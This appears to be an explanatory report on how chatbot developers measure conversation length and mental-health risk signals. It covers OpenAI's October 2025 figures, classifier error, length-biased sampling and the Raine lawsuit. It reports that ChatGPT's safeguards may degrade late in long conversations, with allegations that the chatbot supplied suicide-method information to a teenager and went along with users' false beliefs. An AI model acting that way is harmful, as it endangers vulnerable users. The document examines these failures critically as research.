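# Conversation length and late-turn risk signals in data from deployed chatbots

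## What is production telemetry, and why does it matter for long conversations?

Production telemetry is the measurements a developer takes from live use of its product. A chatbot is a program that answers written messages using a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. Its telemetry comes from people's real conversations with it, whereas in a test the developer chooses the messages. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI calls its pre-release tests "offline evaluations". It deliberately picks hard examples for them and warns that the error rates do not represent average live traffic.

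Most published figures on chatbot use concern OpenAI's ChatGPT. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 900 million a week. At that scale, a sign of distress that appears in one user in ten thousand affects 90,000 people every week, but a random sample of a thousand users would most likely include none of them. Outsiders studying rare events in chatbot use therefore depend heavily on what developers count and choose to publish.

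### What a developer can record

The most obvious record is the text of the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Other records show when each message arrived, which account sent it, and which version of the model replied. The developer can then add its own labels. Some of this record-keeping can be inferred from how the product behaves. By October 2025, OpenAI had added reminders to take a break during long sessions, which requires timing each person's use. It had also begun to move sensitive conversations to safer models, which requires a label on the conversation and a record of the model in use. Neither feature shows how long the company keeps such records or whether its analysts can sort them by position in a conversation.

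"Length" can mean several things here, so the units need fixing.

- A **turn** is one user message and the reply to it. Someone asks for a leek soup recipe and gets one: that is one turn.
- A **conversation** is one chat thread, which its user may leave and resume. If the cook returns to the thread on Thursday to ask about freezing the soup, the conversation now has two turns.
- A **session** is a stretch of continuous use, measured in time. If the cook spends forty minutes on Thursday between the soup thread and a new one about a tax form, that is one session and two conversations.

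The length of a session doesn't determine the length of a conversation, since a three-hour session can consist of twenty short conversations and a 200-turn conversation can build up over a month of ten-minute sessions. A "late turn" is a turn deep in a conversation, though researchers have no agreed cut-off.

The labels come from a **classifier**, a program (often a language model) that marks whether a message or conversation shows a given sign. Given the message "I can't see a reason to go on", a classifier for suicidal thoughts might return a probability of 80 percent, and the developer decides how high the probability must be to count as a flag. Some classifiers process one message at a time, and others process a whole conversation. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and MIT built 25 classifiers that label entire conversations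 for cues such as loneliness or possible dependence on the chatbot. They expected some wrong labels and presented the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use, without claiming high precision for any single exchange. A label on a whole conversation also doesn't show where in the conversation the cue appeared.

### From one chat to a published percentage

In an invented example, a man opens a thread on Monday evening to complain about his job and writes 30 messages. On Wednesday he returns to the thread and writes 50 more, bringing the conversation to 80 turns over two sessions. In his 71st message he mentions that the neighbours' radio has started giving him instructions.

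To turn this into a statistic, the developer first samples conversations, which may or may not include his. It then removes names and other personal details, runs the classifier and counts the flags. OpenAI's general study of how people use ChatGPT followed roughly this order. According to the summary in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the team sampled more than a million conversations, removed personal information and had AI models classify the messages, with no human reading the raw text. The team ran pre-approved queries in a secure environment that released results only for groups.

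The last step is to divide, and the choice of denominator greatly affects the result. Suppose 2 million people used the chatbot that week and 1,000 of them had at least one flagged message. The **weekly user prevalence**, the share of active people with at least one flagged message or conversation, is 0.05 percent. If those 2 million people wrote 100 million messages and the classifier flagged 3,000, the **message prevalence**, the share of all messages with a flag, is 0.003 percent. Both percentages correctly describe the same week. The man with the radio adds one person to the first count no matter how often he returns to the subject, but he adds one message to the second count each time he does. OpenAI published percentages of both kinds in October 2025.

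The raw record included the message's position, 71, but neither percentage preserves it. A developer that wants to know whether warning signs cluster late has to count separately for each turn or band of turns. A reader can't recover those counts from the weekly total alone.

### How classifier errors change the count

Two numbers describe how well a classifier performs. **Precision** is the share of flagged items that actually show the sign. If a classifier flags ten messages and seven of them express suicidal thoughts, its precision is 70 percent. **Recall** is the share of items showing the sign that were flagged. If the week contained fourteen such messages and the classifier caught those seven, its recall is 50 percent. Lowering the threshold for flagging usually raises recall and reduces precision.

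OpenAI compares detecting rare signs to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 100 of a million users have the condition, a classifier that catches 90 of them (90 percent recall) and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision is then around 8 percent, and it flags 0.11 percent of users when the true share is 0.01 percent. A developer that has measured its classifier's error rates can correct for them, but readers can do so only if the developer publishes those rates along with the percentage.

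Long conversations also make the classifier's job harder. OpenAI points out in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress, and that the signals may be scattered across many messages. A question about the dose of a common painkiller is harmless in most threads, but a classifier that receives only that message cannot identify the exceptions, so its recall may well fall in the late turns that matter here.

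### Why turn 80 differs from turn 1

A language model doesn't retain a chat between turns, so each time the user sends a message, the chatbot's software gives the model the earlier conversation along with the new message. The model produces its reply from all of that text. At turn 1, the input is the developer's standing instructions and a single message. By turn 80, if each turn adds 250 words, the input also includes nearly 20,000 words of earlier conversation, much of which the model wrote.

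The same model works from very different input at turn 1 and turn 80. By turn 80, the standing instructions are a small fraction of the text. If the reply at turn 20 went along with a false belief, that reply is now part of what the model works from in later turns. Products also limit how much text the model can take in at once. Past that limit, the software has to cut or condense something, which may be the passage where the user first mentioned being in trouble. A good reply at turn 1 is therefore weak evidence about replies at turn 80, though this doesn't prove that late replies are worse. A longer history can also help, since it gives the model more evidence that something is wrong.

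### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on August 26, 2025, describes how ChatGPT should respond to people in crisis and where it had fallen short. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that as an exchange grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In safety training, a developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and steer people towards help. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT gives a hotline the first time a user brings up suicidal intent, as it should, but much later in a drawn-out exchange it could produce a reply that its safeguards are meant to prevent.

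The admission is some evidence that such failures happen, because OpenAI holds the records and had little to gain by making it. But OpenAI gave no failure rate, did not define a long interaction in turns or hours, and said of its evidence only that it had "learned over time". We therefore can't tell from the admission how often the failures happen or at which turn they start.

In the same statement, OpenAI also described a second layer of protection, classifiers that automatically block replies that break the safety rules. It acknowledged that these classifiers had let some content through, usually because they underestimated its severity. A dangerous late reply therefore reaches the user only if the model produces it and the classifier fails to block it. If a developer uses the same classifier to count unsafe replies, the count will also leave out the ones it missed.

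### The Raine lawsuit

OpenAI's statement referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming any. On the day it appeared, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide on April 11, 2025. In the complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, came to confide in it, and over the following months received information about suicide methods from it.

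Part of the complaint concerns telemetry. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image Adam sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. They allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They also allege that by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and that the traffic eventually passed 650 messages a day, or about 325 turns, since the figure counts messages in both directions. The lawyers say the last image he uploaded scored 0 percent for self-harm risk, even though months of earlier conversation made its meaning unmistakable. If that is right, the classifier failed because it lacked context.

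Even if the numbers are accurate, they don't settle the question about length. Hours and messages per day measure how heavily someone uses a product, and the family describes thousands of chats, so we can't tell from the complaint's totals how many turns any one conversation had. Flagged messages increased, but by the same account the total number of messages was also climbing steeply, and without weekly totals we can't tell whether the flagged share rose. The lawyers present the scores as what OpenAI's systems recorded, but they may come from a later run on the saved chats. Outside developers can run OpenAI's moderation tool themselves, and a complaint is filed before a court can compel a company to hand over its records.

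OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company's answer to the court blamed misuse of the product in breach of its terms, and cited Adam's messages about having had suicidal thoughts since he was 11. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

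In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the Superior Court of California joined the case with eleven others on February 3, 2026, although Matthew Raine opposed this. The lawyers who asked to join the cases expected to seek terabytes of stored data from the parties, so the litigation may reveal records that OpenAI has not published. It has moved slowly, and MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) that the judge was still deciding in August 2026 which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs.

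### Why tests before release contain few long conversations

A short test is easy to build because the tester only has to write a question and grade the answer, and can reuse the question to compare models. A test of turn 80 also needs 79 earlier turns. If the tester writes them all in advance, the scripted replies won't be the ones the model being tested would have given. If a person or a second program plays the user, every run goes differently and there is far more text to grade. The number of possible conversations also multiplies with each turn, so even a large set of long ones covers very little of what users might do. And if most real conversations are short, a test set meant to resemble ordinary use will contain few long ones.

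Academic researchers face the same costs. One study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide listed the absence of any multi-turn interaction among its limitations (Fortune, 2025). In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI's safety report on its later model GPT-5 to argue that the company had judged GPT-4o, the model Adam used, almost entirely on single prompts. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions in the single-prompt test, but 73.5 percent in a later test with several turns. The lawyers do not show that the requests in the two tests were equally difficult, so length alone may not account for the gap, and several turns is still far fewer than 80.

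OpenAI has since done more to test long conversations. In October 2025 it announced a new set of challenging ones, chosen because models were likely to fail on them, and in February 2026 it mentioned new methods for simulating extended conversations about mental health. Such tests can show that a model fails late in a conversation under chosen conditions, but data from live use is needed to show how often people have conversations that long and what happens when they do. In particular, live data is needed to determine whether risk rises during a conversation, so that one with no unsafe reply before turn 80 is more likely to produce one at that turn than it was at turn 1.

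## How long are real chatbot conversations, and how is length counted?

Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil, has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about card delivery. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) counted the customers' turns in 4,000 real conversations, 1,000 for each of four versions of the chatbot. The median was three turns, and the 95th percentile was ten. In 24.3 percent of conversations, the customer wrote only one message.

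The published percentages are cumulative, but subtracting them from one another gives a fuller breakdown:

| Turns in the conversation | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 to 5 | 39.2% |
| 6 or 7 | 13.4% |
| 8 or more | 10.6% |

The customers also typed very little, a median of 19 words per conversation. They wrote 200 or more words in only 0.1 percent of conversations, about four of the 4,000. The researchers, who wanted a benchmark for simulated customers, counted only the customers' words.

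We shouldn't expect the same numbers from a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. A bank customer arrives with one problem, and the conversation ends when the chatbot solves it or passes the customer to a person. Even within the bank, length may depend on the subject. In a comparison group of 226 Nubank chats on topics other than card delivery, only 4.0 percent reached eight turns and none had just one. But someone had filtered that group down from 1,000 chats, and the researchers had no record of how, so the filter may have removed the single-turn chats.

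### Public chat collections

Outside researchers studying general chatbots have relied on two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from websites where visitors could try out and compare chatbots. These conversations average about two turns. WildChat (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations and just over 2.5 million turns, or roughly 2.5 turns per conversation. Its users agreed to have their chats collected and published in return for free access to OpenAI's models.

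Both methods of recruitment probably favour short conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic compared the topics in the two collections. They found more conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that tested the models' abilities and limits, and many requests in WildChat for image-generator prompts. Someone who wants to see whether a chatbot can solve a riddle may well leave after one answer. People who know that strangers will read their chats are also less likely to spend weeks confiding in a chatbot. The two averages are therefore poor evidence of how often such conversations happen, and they describe the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024.

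### Messages in a day

A third kind of record comes from the user's own device. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Aura, a parental monitoring app with an optional keyboard that records what a child types into other apps. The study covers 3,363 young people in the United States who used at least one AI chatbot app between January and September 2025.

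The keyboard doesn't record where one conversation ends and the next begins, so the researchers grouped messages into "user-app-days". A user-app-day is everything one person types into one app on one day. They chose a day because session length varies so much between people that any shorter window would be arbitrary and would split long exchanges. As a result, a chat that runs past midnight counts as two entries, and several unrelated chats in the same app on one day count as one.

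The median app-day had 6 messages, but the mean was 44.5 and the maximum was 2,865. The keyboard records only the user's side, so a message here is roughly a turn. The mean is seven times the median because a minority of very busy days pulls it up. In the published quartiles, a quarter of app-days had no more than 2 messages and three quarters had no more than 27. Even if every day in the lower three quarters had been at the top of its quartile, those days would account for less than 20 percent of all messages, so the busiest quarter produced at least 80 percent.

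Days of use are just as uneven. Over the nine months, the median user typed into a chatbot app on 4 days, while one user did so on 247.

So most messages in these data were sent on days with a great many, even though a typical day has only a handful. Busy days also differ in content. Most app-days involved using the chatbot as a tool, such as for homework, but word counts were highest on days with violent content, followed by sexual role-play, romantic role-play and emotional support. Someone who looked only at the median day would learn little about the use that worries parents. The 2,865 messages may belong to one very long conversation or to fifty ordinary ones.

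### Two averages for teenagers

OpenAI published its first figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on October 7, 2026, in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the average teenager spends less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and less than 2 percent use it for more than three hours straight.

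The figures describe ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that OpenAI places people in this version if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. "Teenagers" therefore means accounts that OpenAI has identified as teenagers'. This excludes teenagers who claim to be adults and write convincingly enough to pass, and it includes some adults whom the system misjudges. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI pubblica dati positivi su ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives the period as about two months, which fits the seven weeks between the launch and the report.

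It is unclear from the press accounts whether "less than 2 percent" is the share of teenagers who had such a session at least once in the whole period or the share who had one on a given day. The second would be much more serious. Among a million teenagers over two months, there would be 15,000 sessions if 1.5 percent had a single three-hour session each, but around 900,000 if 1.5 percent had one on each day.

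Measuring hours "straight" also requires a rule about pauses. Suppose a boy chats from four o'clock until half past seven, with twenty minutes off for dinner. If a session ends after ten minutes without a message, he has had two sessions, and neither may be over three hours. If it ends after thirty minutes, he has had one session of three and a half hours. A shorter cutoff therefore lowers the published percentage even if teenagers' behavior stays the same.

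InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that over 80 percent of the teenagers with sessions above three hours had made at least one request related to learning. The figure doesn't measure how much of their time went to learning. A girl who asks for the date of a battle and then spends three hours in a romantic role-play would count towards the 80 percent.

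The other average is much lower. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues studied 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17 whose families used Aura. Five of the study's eight authors worked for Aura. Of the 6,488, 2,072 had used a generative AI app between September 2024 and April 2025. These users spent a mean of 2.37 minutes a day on such apps and a median of 0.18 minutes (11 seconds). The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day.

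The two figures measure different things, so the difference between them does not show that use grew sixfold in the eighteen months between the datasets, or that either figure is wrong.

- **What counts as time.** The Aura study relied mainly on active typing in mobile apps, with some network data for ChatGPT. It left out voice chats and anything done in a web browser, and typing time doesn't include the minutes a child spends reading a reply. OpenAI can record use in browsers as well as in its app.
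- **Which days count.** An average of 11 seconds a day makes sense only if the researchers also counted the many days on which a child didn't use AI at all. If OpenAI averaged over only the days on which a teenager opened ChatGPT, its figure would come out higher for the same behaviour.
- **Who counts.** Aura's users live in families that pay to monitor their children, and such parents may also restrict what the children do. The study covered all generative AI apps, although 79 percent of the AI users had used ChatGPT.

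The Aura sample included young children, but the 13- to 17-year-olds who used AI also averaged about 2.4 minutes.

These choices can change the result a lot. Suppose a girl uses ChatGPT on two days a week for 30 minutes each time, and types for 5 of those 30 minutes. She averages 30 minutes per day of use, but 8.6 minutes a day over the whole week, or 1.4 if only typing counts.

The Aura average also excludes young people who never used AI. Including all 6,488 young people lowers the mean from 2.37 minutes to about 45 seconds.

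### Why the mean says little about heavy use

In the Aura data, a quarter of AI users averaged no more than 0.04 minutes a day, half no more than 0.18, and three quarters no more than 0.84. By the same arithmetic as for messages, the top quarter accounts for at least 88 percent of the total time. The mean of 2.37 minutes a day is well above what most users spend and far below what the heaviest users spend.

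Maheux and colleagues published the median, quartiles and maximum along with the mean, so a reader can work this out. For OpenAI's teenage users, the press reports give only an upper limit on the mean and one point in the tail. The mean would be 14 minutes if every teenager spent 14 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but also if 5 percent spent three hours a day over several sittings and the rest spent about five minutes. A school counsellor would want to know which is closer to the truth, but both fit the two published numbers.

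### Why turns, tokens, minutes and weeks rank users differently

Suppose a developer wants to study its "heavy users" and must decide who qualifies. The table shows four invented users, each with one conversation. It includes counts of tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that language models process.

| Person | Turns | Tokens | Minutes | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who pastes in long contracts | 8 | 80,000 | 60 | 1 |
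| Teenager in a fast role-play | 300 | 20,000 | 150 | 1 |
| Student who reads long answers slowly | 25 | 15,000 | 240 | 1 |
| Widower who returns to the same thread | 60 | 12,000 | 120 | 12 |

Each of them ranks first on one measure. A study that selected the longest conversations by tokens would pick the lawyer, who is probably at little risk, and rank the widower last.

The right measure of length depends on the worry. Tokens matter most if the worry is that the developer's standing instructions get lost in other text, or that the software has to cut the start of the conversation. Turns matter more if each reply is another chance for the chatbot to agree with a false belief. Minutes are the natural measure for lost sleep, especially if the developer also knows the time of day. For people who slowly come to depend on a chatbot, the number of weeks they keep coming back may be more informative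 than any of these, and counting turns per conversation can fail to reveal the pattern at all if they start a new thread every evening.

Even tokens can be counted in two ways. The 80-turn conversation described earlier contains about 20,000 words, but the model processes the whole thread again at every turn, so a developer that adds up everything the model processed gets about 800,000. This total makes long conversations look far more dominant, because it grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, while the length of the conversation itself grows in proportion to the number of turns.

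A conversation also has no fixed end, since its user can always come back. The conversation of the man with the radio would be 30 turns long if counted on Tuesday and 80 if counted on Thursday. Any study that covers a fixed period cuts off some threads that began before it or continued after it, and threads that run for weeks are more likely to be cut off. The longest conversation in such a study may therefore be only part of a longer thread.

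### Length-biased sampling

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 conversations, of which 900 have 3 turns and 100 have 50. If a developer picks conversations at random, about 10 percent of its sample will be long ones. If it picks turns at random and looks up the conversations they belong to, about 65 percent of its picks will come from long conversations, because those contain 5,000 of the 7,700 turns.

This is length-biased sampling, in which a conversation's chance of selection rises with its length. It also changes the average. The mean length of the 1,000 conversations is 7.7 turns, but if we pick turns at random, the mean length of the conversations they come from is 33.5 turns. If *L* is the length of a conversation, the first mean is E[*L*] and the second is E[*L*²]/E[*L*], which equals the first mean plus the variance of *L* divided by the first mean. The two are equal only when all conversations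 have the same length, and the gap widens as the tail gets longer.

Which percentage to use depends on whether the question is about conversations or the chatbot's output. In this example, only 10 percent of conversations reach an eleventh turn, but these long conversations contain 65 percent of the output, and 52 percent of all replies come at the eleventh turn or later. A safety team can therefore be right that long conversations are rare even when most of its chatbot's replies come late in one.

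The Nubank data show the same effect in a milder form. Conversations with eight or more turns are 10.6 percent of the total but contain at least a fifth of all turns. This minimum assumes that they all stopped at exactly eight turns and that every shorter conversation was as long as its band in the table allows.

The bias toward long conversations also appears when length is measured in time rather than turns. If sessions can start at any time, a three-hour session is twelve times as likely as a fifteen-minute one to be under way at eight in the evening. A thread that someone returns to every week for twelve weeks can appear in twelve weekly samples, while a one-off request for a soup recipe can appear in only one. When a published figure comes from "a random sample of our traffic", the reader needs to know whether the sample was of messages, conversations, people or moments.

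### The two sampling strategies in Clio

Tamkin and colleagues describe two ways to sample conversations for Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising how people use its chatbot Claude. An analyst can draw Claude's replies at random and then remove duplicates, so that each conversation appears at most once. Or the analyst can draw conversations directly, so that each has the same chance of being selected.

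Removing the duplicates looks as if it should cure the length bias, but mostly it doesn't. A conversation enters the first kind of sample if the draw picks at least one of its replies. If the analyst draws a share *p* of all replies, a conversation with *n* turns gets in with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is close to *n* times *p*, so a conversation of 50 turns is still nearly 17 times as likely to get in as one of 3 turns. For the 1,000 conversations above, the expected results are these:

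| Share of replies drawn | 3-turn conversations in sample | 50-turn conversations in sample | Long ones as share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 4.9 | 64% |
| 1% | 27 | 40 | 60% |
| 10% | 244 | 99 | 29% |
| 100% | 900 | 100 | 10% |

Duplicate conversations are common only when the analyst samples a large share of the traffic, which a company that handles millions of messages a day is unlikely to do. At low sampling rates, there are almost no duplicates to remove.

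Whether a study draws conversations or replies first can change findings that seem unrelated to length. In a random sample of a million Claude.ai conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that web and mobile app development was the largest category of tasks, at over 10 percent. If conversations about code run longer than requests for poems, drawing replies first would raise the share of code. If emotional conversations also run long, their share would rise too, and a reader might overestimate how many people confide in a chatbot.

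Drawing replies first is still useful because it captures more long conversations. If one conversation in a thousand passes 80 turns, a direct sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about ten of them, too few to study. The analyst can correct the bias from drawing replies by weighting each conversation by one divided by its chance of selection. At low sampling rates, this weight is roughly proportional to one divided by the number of turns, so a 50-turn conversation counts about a fiftieth as much as a single-turn one. In the earlier example, this brings the share of long conversations back to 10 percent. The correction works only if the analyst has kept the number of turns for each sampled conversation.

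Clio does keep the number of turns in each conversation, which it counts directly. Anthropic could therefore produce a table like the one for Nubank, at least for the Free and Pro users the study covered. The study left out business customers and everyone who reaches the model through other companies' software. A table showing the number of conversations at each length would let outsiders calculate what share of conversations are long and what share of all turns those conversations contain, which they can't do from an average number of minutes.

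## What did OpenAI disclose in October 2025, and what can be inferred from it?

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a serious mental health problem in a given week and how many messages contain such signs. The table's last column converts the user percentages to numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
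|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The first row covers possible emergencies. OpenAI's labelling guidelines also include milder signs, such as isolated delusions, but it is unclear whether the 0.07 percent figure includes them. The figure might therefore exclude a man who comes to believe over 300 turns that he has discovered a new law of physics, but who still sleeps and goes to work. The emotional reliance category covers possible signs that someone is attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, so someone who just enjoys a chat every evening shouldn't count.

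OpenAI called these figures its best current estimates. It said they might change materially as it refined its definitions and methods and as users' behaviour changed, and that later measurements might not be directly comparable.

### From percentages to people

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* made the same conversion to people. Because OpenAI rounded its percentages, 0.07 percent could mean anything from 520,000 to 600,000, and these are accounts rather than people. In OpenAI's general usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) expected accounts to somewhat outnumber people, since one person can have two email addresses or use ChatGPT on two devices without logging in.

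The three groups can also overlap, because the same person may show signs of both suicidal intent and emotional reliance. Gizmodo added the groups together to get "nearly three million people", which is right only if nobody belongs to more than one. If the groups overlap as much as possible, the total is 1.2 million. Landymore, in *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, wrote that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. That is double OpenAI's estimate and matches the sum of the suicide and reliance groups.

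We also can't infer the yearly total from a weekly figure. If the same 1.2 million people wrote about suicide plans every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million, but if they were different people each week, it would be over 60 million. The actual total is presumably somewhere in between. How often the same people return matters for long conversations, because someone who returns to the subject for months has far more chance to build up a very long thread.

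### How many flagged messages does a flagged user write?

OpenAI gave both a user rate and a message rate, so we can estimate how many flagged messages the average flagged user writes in a week:

flagged messages per flagged user = (message prevalence ÷ weekly user prevalence) × average messages per user

The average number of weekly messages per user has to come from another source. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2,627 million messages a day in late June 2025, or about 18.4 billion a week. With 700 million weekly users, that is about 26 messages each. This gives roughly 4 flagged messages per flagged user for psychosis or mania (0.01 ÷ 0.07 × 26) and roughly 5 for emotional reliance (0.03 ÷ 0.15 × 26).

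Rounding alone makes the first result quite uncertain. A published 0.01 percent could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015 percent, so the answer for psychosis or mania could be anywhere from 2 to 6. For reliance, the range is about 4 to 6. The calculation also needs several assumptions:

- The average user wrote as many messages per week in October as in the early summer.
- Both sources cover the same kinds of account. Chatterji and colleagues counted messages on consumer plans only, and OpenAI didn't specify which plans its October estimates cover.
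- OpenAI counted only users' messages. If its total also included the chatbot's replies but it flagged only what users wrote, both results would double.
- The user rate and the message rate use the same definition of the sign.

The suicide figures don't meet the last condition. OpenAI counted users only if they gave explicit signs of possible planning or intent, but its message count also included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. Someone who writes "sometimes I wish I wouldn't wake up" might add to the message rate without adding to the user rate. The same arithmetic would give about 9 messages per user, but an unknown number of those messages came from people outside the 0.15 percent.

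Even where the calculation works, it gives only an average. An average of 4 could mean that three quarters of flagged users wrote one such message each and the rest wrote 13 each. We also don't know how many messages these people wrote in total. If they wrote the usual 26, about one in seven showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If they were heavy users who wrote 260, about one in seventy did.

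Most importantly for late-turn risk, the calculation doesn't show where in a conversation the flagged messages occurred. Four flagged messages could each have opened a separate conversation, or they could be turns 77 to 80 of a single one.

### Why a rare sign is hard to count

Suppose that the true share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is 0.07 percent, and that OpenAI's classifier has a recall of 90 percent. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other users, which is its false-positive rate. Among 800 million users:

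- 560,000 show the signs, and the classifier catches 504,000 of them.
- About 799.4 million do not, and the classifier wrongly flags about 799,000 of them.

The classifier therefore flags about 1.3 million people, or 0.163 percent of users, but only 39 percent of them show the signs. A developer that published the raw count would report more than twice the true rate, even though its classifier correctly left 99.9 percent of people without the signs unflagged.

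To recover the true share *p*, the developer needs the share of users the classifier flags (*q*), its recall (*r*) and its false-positive rate (*f*):

*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

In the example, the true share is (0.163% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) = 0.07%. Multiplying the flagged share by precision and dividing by recall gives the same answer.

OpenAI said it accepts some false positives to get useful recall, but it did not publish its precision, recall or false-positive rate. It also didn't make clear whether 0.07 percent is the raw share of users flagged or an already corrected estimate. If the figure is raw, the false-positive rate must be below 0.07 percent, since false positives can't outnumber all the flags. The table shows how much would still depend on that rate, assuming 90 percent recall and a raw figure of exactly 0.07 percent.

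| False-positive rate | True share of users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.078% | 622,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.067% | 533,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.044% | 356,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.022% | 178,000 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than three, even though the worse classifier wrongly flags only one in 2,000 people without the signs. Low recall would raise the estimate. If 90 percent of the flags were correct but the classifier caught only half of the people it should, the true number would be about a million.

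Heavy users are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier processes messages one at a time and wrongly flags one in 100,000, a person who writes 26 messages in a week has a 0.026 percent chance of a false flag. A person who writes 1,000 has a chance of about 1 percent, nearly forty times as high. Heavy users would therefore be overrepresented among flagged users even if heavy use had nothing to do with psychosis. Researchers who use such flags to study whether long conversations are dangerous have to correct for this.

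### Did ChatGPT's replies improve?

OpenAI also claimed that ChatGPT's replies had become safer. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the change to an October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI gave three kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse because all appear as percentages in the same announcement.

| Evidence | Older model | Psychosis, mania and related signs | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
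|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in non-compliant replies in live traffic | GPT-5 of August 15 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies on hard conversations, as rated by clinicians | GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Share of compliant replies in automated tests | GPT-5 of August 15 | from 27% to 92% | from 77% to 91% | from 50% to 97% |

Only the first row describes real use. A non-compliant reply is one that doesn't fully meet OpenAI's own guidelines, so the category may include clumsy answers as well as dangerous ones. OpenAI reported a 65 percent fall in these replies but not the starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 20 percent to 7, or from 1 percent to 0.35. Because hundreds of thousands of people show signs of a crisis every week, those two cases would mean very different numbers of non-compliant replies.

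The new model may also account for only part of the fall. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributed the fall to the model together with "additional safeguards", and it had begun to send some sensitive conversations to safer models. Which of these helped makes no difference to a user, but it matters when judging whether the model itself has become more reliable.

The clinicians' ratings are valuable because they come from outside the automated system, but they don't confirm the live figures. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies to challenging conversations, comparing the new model with GPT-4o, which is older than the August version of GPT-5. They found a smaller improvement than OpenAI measured in live traffic, possibly because the conversations were harder than ordinary ones or because the clinicians were stricter than whatever graded the live replies.

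The clinicians also often disagreed. Two of them gave the same verdict on a reply 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses. If the disagreements are random, they blur the difference between a good model and a bad one, so the true improvement may be larger than reported. But if the clinicians could tell which model had written a reply and expected the new one to be better, that bias would make the improvement look larger than it is. OpenAI didn't say whether it had hidden which model wrote each reply.

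The automated tests show the largest gains for psychosis and emotional reliance, partly because of how OpenAI built the tests. According to the addendum, OpenAI chose cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. Some of those failures would have been due to chance, since a chatbot can answer the same message well one time and badly the next. Even an unchanged model would therefore tend to do better on these cases when retested. OpenAI warns that such scores do not represent average live traffic, and this also applies to its claim of "over 95%" reliability in long conversations.

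### What is missing from the disclosure

OpenAI didn't break down any live figure by conversation length or turn, which is the most serious gap for assessing late-turn risk. Non-compliant replies could fall by 65 percent overall with almost no improvement late in conversations. Suppose ChatGPT gave 1,000 non-compliant replies in a period before the update, 800 in the first ten turns and 200 later. If the early ones fell by 80 percent to 160 and the late ones by 5 percent to 190, the total would fall by 65 percent to 350, and more than half of the remaining failures would come after the tenth turn. OpenAI's numbers fit this case as well as one in which early and late replies improved equally.

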